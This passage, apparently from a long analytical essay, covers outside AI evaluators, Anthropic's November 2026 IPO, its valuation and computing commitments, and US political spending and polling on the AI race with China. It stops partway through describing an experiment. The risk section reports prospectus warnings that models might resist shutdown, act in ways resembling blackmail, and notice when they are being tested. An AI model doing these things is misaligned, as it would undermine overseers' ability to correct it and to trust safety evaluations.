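The companies brought in outside evaluators first. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff, comparing them to the examiners who work inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The companies keep some control over what the public reads, but outsiders now have much more than the developers' own claims to rely on.

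OpenAI's decision also fits Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good, which he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a safer practice, gets credit for it, and its rivals copy it to keep up. Altman promised to copy this practice within a day. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone else to build more powerful AI faster.

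The White House did more than Trump's remarks had suggested. Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, and the two governments moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said a White House accord on superintelligence had also recommended steps like his embedded evaluators. A hotline is useful if an AI system causes trouble across borders, but it doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI. China had rejected a slowdown before the visit.

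In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing frontier AI development. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and he still wanted export controls on China.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over the calls, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and paying customers benefit when chatbots improve. Companies could also save a lot of money by agreeing not to race, whatever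 they thought about safety.

The plaintiffs' case depends on the calls having been serious. If the chief executives were only advertising, there was no agreement to slow down and the subscribers lost nothing. Amodei had said publicly that he needed legal protection and had asked the government for a narrow waiver, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators on what competitors may discuss.

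## Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026

Two months after Amodei's essay on slowing down, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. On 18 November 2026 the company and its seven co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. About $2 billion of that went to the founders. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) gives the total as about $93.5 billion, including extra shares the banks had an option to buy. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

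Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing power. The $26 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic owes, mostly for computing, in the year to September 2027, so the seven companies will probably get some of the money back as sales. Nvidia had already invested in its other customers in this way on a larger scale.

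The public buyers got very little say in how Anthropic is run. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Shareholders who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares, but they usually can't outvote the founders.

### What Anthropic told investors about AI

Anthropic said in its prospectus that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and do more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had done, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). It described a coming "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Anthropic expects this AI to control robots and laboratory equipment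 and to work for weeks with little human help. Such an AI would be at least AGI as most people use the term, and close to superintelligence.

Anthropic also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a total economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said the figure was probably too low (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). World output was $118 trillion last year, so if IDC's total covers six years, it averages about 3% of world output a year. That would be a very large impact, but much less than one would expect from machines that outperform the best experts at nearly everything.

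Anthropic was more specific about timing when it discussed its own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI roughly doubles the normal pace of progress. On 2 November the company told investors it might be approaching the threshold. On 10 November, in the same amendment that gave the price range for the shares, it said they should treat the threshold as already met. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which follows a Gizmodo report, stresses that this doesn't mean Anthropic has an AI that can improve itself unaided. The statement is still an imminence claim in a legal document, and a doubling in the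 pace of research is easier to measure than AGI.

The prospectus describes China as a danger to Anthropic's business. Anthropic depends on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and it warned that tension with China could interrupt the supply. It also described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used its coding tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). These risks are different from the claim, which developers have made in Washington, that the US is in an AI race with China.

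Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that competition, especially from Chinese models, was weakening Anthropic's power to set prices (*Anthropic's monster IPO is coming. Here's what to know*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Officials may care whether China builds AGI first, but shareholders can lose a lot of money to a Chinese model that is cheap and nearly as good.

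### What the law made Anthropic disclose

American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks of buying them. Buyers can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important or leaves out something they needed to know, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. The legal protection that covers forecasts by companies already on the stock market doesn't apply to an IPO.

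Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that these warnings deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because a prospectus exposes the company to lawsuits, whereas talking about extinction used to have no downside for the company and helped it stand out as the careful lab. This is only partly right, because shareholders sue over dangers that a company left out and hardly ever over ones that it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, so a long list is weak evidence that management believes in any one of them.

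SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed under the same law five months before Anthropic and used about 38 of 277 pages for risks. Anthropic used about 80 of 261 in its draft, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. So the law doesn't require an AI developer to write 80 pages about risks. Anthropic may have written more because it was more worried, or because its chief executive had already said so much about the risks in public that leaving them out would have been reckless.

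The wording is also vaguer than Evan Hubinger's public estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction, since "could pose" is true whether the chance is one in a million, 10% or 50%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to look like a normal company, and that it understated how much it would be willing to give up for safety.

Anthropic's narrower admissions are harder to explain as marketing. It told investors that its models may notice when researchers are testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A company that wanted only to make its product sound powerful would have little reason to say this. Anthropic also said that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors that don't take them, but it didn't say how much it spends on safety.

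### What the price assumed

Anthropic sold $16.3 billion of AI services in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). Its third-quarter sales were therefore about $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but only about $1.3 billion of losses came from its operations. The company had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase in what it owed the lenders as a loss. This and similar items came to $94.3 billion.

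At $83 a share, the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sale were worth $1.1 trillion. Employee options and other promises of shares add about 4.9 billion more, which brings the company's value to $1.5 trillion, or 22 times annual sales. The larger figure is a better guide to what buyers paid, because the holders of those promises will share in the profits too.

The growth needed to justify a value of $1.5 trillion can be estimated by assuming that buyers want a return of 10% a year and that by late 2031 Anthropic is an established company worth 25 times its annual profit. It would then have to be worth $2.4 trillion, which requires an annual profit of $97 billion. The sales needed depend on the share of sales it keeps as profit. The last two columns repeat the calculation for $126, the price on 4 December.

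| Profit per dollar of sales in 2031 | Sales needed, at $83 a share | Growth a year | Sales needed, at $126 a share | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $644 billion | 57% | $982 billion | 71% |
| 25 cents | $387 billion | 42% | $589 billion | 54% |
| 35 cents | $276 billion | 32% | $421 billion | 44% |

The sums leave out any new shares that Anthropic issues before 2031, which would raise all these figures.

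The IPO price implied that Anthropic would grow 42% a year, or about 3% a month, for five years. That is slightly slower than its growth in September, its slowest recent month. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports a calculation by the former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget that Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Growth recovered in October, when sales projected over a full year rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion.

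Present sales support only a small part of the $1.5 trillion price. If Anthropic's annual sales stayed at $68 billion permanently and it kept 25% as profit, it would earn $17 billion a year. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay $170 billion for those earnings, or 11% of the price. Even 11% is an overestimate, because Anthropic has to keep developing models to maintain its sales. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* uses this figure to argue that the company's margins aren't comparable with those of ordinary software firms.

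The other nine-tenths of the price depends on growth, which may not require AGI. Anthropic could grow by selling something like today's AI to many more businesses, but in September it already had about 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, including more than half of the Fortune 500. If it had only those customers in 2031, each would have to spend an average of $32 million a year to bring in $387 billion, up from less than $6 million now. That is the cost of more than 200 employees at $150,000 each. Anthropic therefore needs either several times as many large customers or AI that does a good deal of its customers' work, which would be close to what it calls Powerful AI.

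Buyers in the IPO paid less relative to Anthropic's sales than private investors had in May, when the company raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had a yearly sales rate of $47 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the May valuation at 20.5 times sales. The IPO price was 18.6 times the October sales rate, so all of the increase in value since May came from higher sales. In early December, at $126 a share, the ratio was 28, so buyers were paying much more for expected growth than IPO buyers had.

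### The $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has signed contracts and leases to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The total includes at least $121 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary. Some of the agreements run until 2045. Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030.

Anthropic would need faster growth to support these contracts than to justify its IPO price. If sales grew by 42% a year, it would take in roughly $660 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, and the commitments would use up 68% of that. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and made an operating loss of $567 million. Sales would have to grow by nearly 60% a year to keep the commitments to half of revenue. Some of the contracts are conditional, so Anthropic may not have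 to pay the full amount.

Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash in June, nearly everything it had ever raised, and its November share sales added more than $100 billion. Together, these sums would cover about half of the spending due by 2030 if Anthropic never sold anything again.

Anthropic's contracts are stronger evidence of what its managers expect than anything in their essays, because the company can't easily back out of $900 billion in commitments. But the managers don't carry all of the risk. If the growth doesn't come, Google, Amazon and the companies that built data centres for Anthropic would lose much of what it had promised them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the International Monetary Fund fears that these arrangements could lead to a "triple whammy", in which share prices fall, borrowers find their debts harder to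 repay and suppliers don't get the revenue they were counting on, all at the same time.

### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI also raised money in 2026, but from private investors. The round valued it at $852 billion and included $30 billion from Nvidia (Field, 2026, *Anthropic has officially filed to go public*). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was reportedly about $10 billion, so that valuation is about 21 times its annualized sales, almost the same multiple as Anthropic's at the IPO. The private investors paid a higher multiple, since OpenAI's sales were presumably lower when they invested.

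Altman called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised" because of concern over AI safety. Waiting also let OpenAI avoid publishing its accounts in an autumn when investors were reading such accounts closely. On 4 December a report that the company had missed its revenue targets pushed down nearly all AI shares. OpenAI therefore had a second reason to wait, which it would have been less eager to announce, though Altman's stated reason may still be true.

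### The fall in AI shares

In mid-August, Anthropic's shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. That figure was still circulating at the end of September, when the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) described the leaked draft of the prospectus. A month later, some investors cut the figure to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic gave them financial details at a private event (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*). Expectations then fell to about $1.3 trillion as investors took in the drop in quarterly growth from about 145% to 45%.

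The warning that AI might end humanity had no obvious effect on Anthropic's valuation, while a slower quarter helped reduce it by hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison is imperfect, because AI shares in general were falling in October and would probably have lowered Anthropic's valuation anyway.

The worst day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) that the PHLX index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November.

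Investors gave several reasons. They doubted that the trillions being spent on chips and data centres would earn a return quickly enough, and disliked how much of the money was borrowed. Borrowing was also becoming more expensive as bond yields rose (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) also cites the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors thought might slow the building of data centres.

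AI was still improving when the shares fell, and in the same weeks AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics. An investor can believe that AGI is imminent and still lose money, because better AI doesn't necessarily bring more profit to the company that makes it. The investment research firm Morningstar calculated that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given quality had fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. Customers got most of that gain. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending would hold up even if prices fell another 90%, as long as usage keeps growing as it has.

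Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund avoided this problem by investing in energy, chip and data-centre companies, which earn money from spending on AI whether or not AGI arrives and whichever developer builds it. The fund still depended on that spending continuing, and chip makers were among the companies whose shares fell furthest when investors began to doubt that it would. Like Huang, Aschenbrenner gains when people believe his forecast. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI was plausible by 2027, and he had already founded his investment firm when the essay came out in June 2024.

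### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, a third above the IPO price, and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they fell below $83, and the next day they touched $73.85 (CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). They closed at a record $126 on 4 December. The company's value, counting all promised shares, rose from $1.3 trillion to $2.3 trillion in nine days.

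What people learned about the future of AI in those nine days was not enough to justify a trillion-dollar change in Anthropic's value. Part of the explanation is that few of the shares were available to trade, about 1.2 billion out of more than 13 billion. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market analysis, notes that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 will have to buy the shares on 21 December. JPMorgan expects them to buy $12.7 billion worth, less than half a day's trading. Existing shareholders may sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, so the price may be quite different in the new year.

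finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) credits the rally partly to Nvidia, whose board had said it didn't intend to take Jensen Huang back but reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November. Anthropic's shares fell below the IPO price the next day and only then began to recover, so his return can't be the whole story.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January in order to meet its safety goals, and Amodei published his second essay, calling for speed limits. The shares rose 15.9% that day. If buyers were paying mainly for Anthropic to reach powerful AI first, a delay of at least six weeks should have lowered the share price.

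*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other news that helped the shares rise. Investors had heard that Anthropic was about to make an announcement on encryption and that its November sales had been good, and MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that evening. So the rise shows that a short slowdown didn't frighten investors, but not that they like slowdowns. On 4 December, the day of the report about OpenAI's missed targets, Anthropic's shares fell at first and then closed 4% up. Buyers seem to have blamed the missed targets on OpenAI losing customers to Anthropic, not on weak demand for AI.

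Economists have measured reactions like these across many companies, which removes some of the noise. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, 2023) sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work a system like ChatGPT could affect. After ChatGPT's release, the most affected companies earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the least affected. Investors were therefore reacting to AI long before anyone could buy shares in its developers, though to a product they could try rather than to a forecast.

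Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) came closer to testing the imminence claim by looking at bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. Long-term rates instead fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. The study covers only those two years, before the models of 2026, and rates move for many other reasons. The rise in bond yields in the autumn of 2026 could reflect a change of mind about AI, but heavy borrowing for data centres would explain it equally well.

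Share prices are a worse guide to the risk of extinction. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, there is a 10% chance that Anthropic's shares become worthless, but the same is true of government bonds, houses and cash. An investor who sells the shares because of that risk has nothing safer to buy. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's debt, writing that if the company kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". A buyer could therefore have paid $126 a share whether or not they believed the warnings in the prospectus.

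## Advertising the race with China to American voters

AI companies and their investors have also told voters that the US is in an AI race with China, mostly in advertisements against laws that would regulate AI. Voters, unlike buyers of Anthropic's shares, can't sue when an advertiser exaggerates, and some of the boldest versions of the claim come from these campaigns.

### The campaign against SB 1047

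California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take steps against disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and barred them from releasing a model that still carried an unreasonable risk of causing one.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that managed $42 billion and owned part of OpenAI, set up a website against the bill. On the site, the firm warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave them a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) used milder language, saying the bill would weaken the country's position "as the global leader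 in technology". Fortune (2024) lists China as one of several objections to the bill, along with vague wording and harm to start-ups and open-source developers.

Fear of lawsuits could plausibly have led American developers to release fewer models or stop letting people download them, and Chinese models could have filled the gap. But the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so it would have covered a Chinese company selling a large enough model there. The leading American developers had also already promised the White House to take safety measures voluntarily.

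Most polls found that voters supported the bill, but the results varied with who commissioned them. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support in May. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59% and 70% in three later polls. In August a pollster working for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28%, after telling more than 1,000 likely voters that the law would make "small startup companies" potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that such rules might drive companies out of the country. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups build. The AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports that 65% supported the bill, including 57% of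 Republicans, and that voters wanted to keep each disputed provision after hearing arguments from both sides.

The campaign didn't persuade the legislature either. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the bill that August. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, as Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress had urged. His main objection, which didn't concern China, was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign but was one of several major opponents, and perhaps not the most politically influential.

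### The American Edge Project

Meta has funded a longer-running campaign through the American Edge Project, a non-profit founded in 2019. The group received $38 million from Meta over two financial years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. It later received another $47.5 million from a donor it did not have to name.

From February to June 2024 the group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads about AI. Between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw them, so it spent two or three cents per viewer. The group warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States, and in one case called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". It asked readers to write to their representatives but didn't say which laws to oppose.

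The group hired or found more likeable messengers for its television advertisements. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes one in which Edward, who runs a small coffee company in Seattle, says that AI has helped his business and complains that politicians are creating unnecessary fear that will "only empower China to leap ahead of America". In another, called "Must Win", the screen turns red and the photograph of the man facing the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 appears. The group's advertisements ran during the presidential debate between Trump and Biden.

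In May 2025 the group spent at least $1 million on a new television advertisement about the race, which Axios (2025) previewed. The narrator says that the future belongs to the country that dominates "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence". That distinction mattered to Meta, which had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

These lines can persuade viewers who think AI is important and dislike the Chinese government, even if they don't believe AGI is near. Some of the advertising was aimed at Trump rather than voters. The day after attending his inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reports.

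### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Its organisers promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Like the White House, they wanted a single, light set of national rules to override state laws. They copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024.

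OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave the network $25 million in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million, according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations for the midterms*. Brockman's donation was personal, and OpenAI itself isn't among the donors named in news reports. The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of the year, counting its affiliates (NOTUS, 2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. It began with a $10 million campaign for national rules (Gizmodo reported on the launch). By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting to defend data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

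Meta put "tens of millions" of dollars into a super PAC against state AI bills that it thought could hurt the country in the race with China, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills*. Taylor Budowich, a Trump ally, founded a group that planned to spend $100 million. He told Fox News that "America will win the AI race against China, period" (*New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*).

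Leading the Future's organisers said much less about China and AI when they addressed voters. One of their first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The narrator called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for investing in technology to "defeat China", without mentioning AI. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the network spent about $747,000 on Gober, nearly half of all the advertising for him, and he won the nomination. Most of the AI super PACs' Texas advertisements left out AI, at a time when most voters were sceptical of it and didn't want data centres nearby.

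In New York, the network wanted to defeat Alex Bores, a Democrat who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to have plans for preventing critical harm, such as the creation of biological weapons, and to report dangerous incidents. The network first attacked him for wanting to regulate AI at state level, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). It later told Manhattan Democrats that Bores had worked for Palantir, which supplies software to the federal immigration agency ICE. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. One of the network's backers was a co-founder of Palantir, and Bores said he had quit the company over its ICE contract.

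These choices are some of the best evidence on whether the race claim persuades voters. The campaign professionals had more than $100 million to spend, and their donors had founded the network partly to stop China, but they mostly campaigned on other issues. They used the claim in a Republican primary in Texas, where it matched what voters already thought.

### Spending by Anthropic and others

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network called Public First, which supports stricter AI rules and letting states keep making their own. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to the network's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using this money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction may have limited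 effect, because a donation for one purpose can often free up a group's other money for elections.

Public First's candidates also talked about beating China. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, wanted to use export controls to win the AI race, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted stronger controls. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the network's Republican arm advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. The two networks' candidates drew opposite conclusions about regulation from the race claim, much as Amodei and Jensen Huang had about chips.

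| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national rulebook | Stricter safeguards, with states free to add their own |
| Best-known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

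The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the Bores figures from Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Stan also cites a tracker's figure of $79 million for AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races. The larger totals include money for state races and figures the groups supplied themselves, which probably explains some of the difference.

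### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future had an 85% success rate, but most of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. More than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries went on Bores alone. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

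The network's biggest gamble in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the network also spent more than $500,000 each on the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown, the senator whose defeat had inspired the network's founders, won election in Ohio by appealing to people's unease about data centres.

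Democrats did well nearly everywhere, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those who favoured stricter rules. A national swing explains these results better than anything the candidates said about AI, so they are poor evidence of what voters thought of AI money.

In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Doug Kelly, who runs American Edge, had claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to get Americans to stop building data centres. The ballot measures are probably the closest thing to a vote on the argument about racing China, because they asked residents to accept local burdens for what supporters describe as a national contest. But people were also voting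 on noise, water and electricity bills, and some may never have heard the argument about China.

The candidates Public First helped elect to Congress included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future had more trouble with some of its winning candidates. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who ended up supporting state regulation of AI. Public First's non-profit had also featured him in a campaign for Republicans who back guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

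Donors had begun to pull back before the election. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The advertising may still work on politicians. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, who studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that members of Congress may be afraid of angering an industry that spends heavily. An AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the network's spokesman pointed out after the election, so a network that wants to stop such laws can do so without winning over the public.

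### What the polls asked

Several organisations have surveyed Americans about the race, and their headlines seem to conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that the public agrees with the White House that the United States must win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes two surveys by his polling firm, Change Research, with nearly the opposite message. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) falls between the two.

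| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 37% said 10; 72% said 6 or more |
| Change Research, 23–28 March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Human Artistry Campaign, published March 2026 | Americans | Support for AI guardrails, copyright protection and US leadership over China | Guardrails and copyright were more popular than leadership |
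| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important, if at all, is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |

RAND paid for its survey from its own income and from gifts, and Pew is a non-partisan research centre. Swartz names no outside client. He paraphrases the Change Research questions and reports "a majority" without percentages, so readers can't tell whether it was 51% or 75%. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, explains that the Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The coalition has an interest in showing that copyright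 is popular. Jones doesn't give the wording of the questions either.

The headline figures from RAND and Pew differ mostly because the two organisations used different cutoffs, although Pew also asked a year later. RAND's 72% includes everyone who gave a score of 6 or more on a scale of 0 to 10, so it counts lukewarm answers. About 45% of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or a 10, close to the 43% who told Pew that leadership was extremely or very important. Adding Pew's "somewhat" answers brings its total to 77%, close to RAND's 72%.

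The Change Research results also differ because its voters had to choose between national leadership and safety rules. RAND and Pew asked people how much they valued something without mentioning any trade-off, which makes it easy to value national leadership. Gallup found something similar to Change Research in September 2025, when 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its AI rules on safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress. If 80 people out of 100 want those rules and 77 think American leadership is at least somewhat important, then at least 57 want both and would have to give up one in a poll that makes them choose. Change Research found the same mixture in its 2025 survey, in which most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

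A forced choice requires voters to accept that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead, which supporters of regulation dispute. As Swartz describes them, the questions also don't specify how large the loss would be. Someone might accept a three-month delay for safer AI but refuse a five-year one.

Who people think is winning also matters. Pew found that 36% of Americans believe China is more advanced in AI and only 12% believe the United States is, while 18% call them equal and the rest are mostly unsure. Some of those who chose strict rules in the Change Research polls may have thought China was already ahead, and so not felt they were giving up a lead. Experts would disagree with them, since the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

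The race advertisers' message is that the United States could fall behind and should therefore hold back on regulation. Pew's figures suggest that many people accept the premise without caring much about the conclusion. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% against 30%), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% against 54%). Women differ from men in the same way. These group figures don't show what any one person thinks, but they give little support to the idea that voters who are told China is winning will want to speed up AI development.

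### A randomised test

Polls can't show whether the race claim changes anyone's mind, because people who agree with it may have agreed before they heard it. Americans were inclined to overrate China before most of these advertisements ran. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults, 52% rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, while 46% rated their own country's that highly. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported these results in January 2019 in a chapter called *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, along with an experiment on race messages.

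Zhang and Dafoe first told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then assigned people at random either to read nothing more or to read one of three short news articles:
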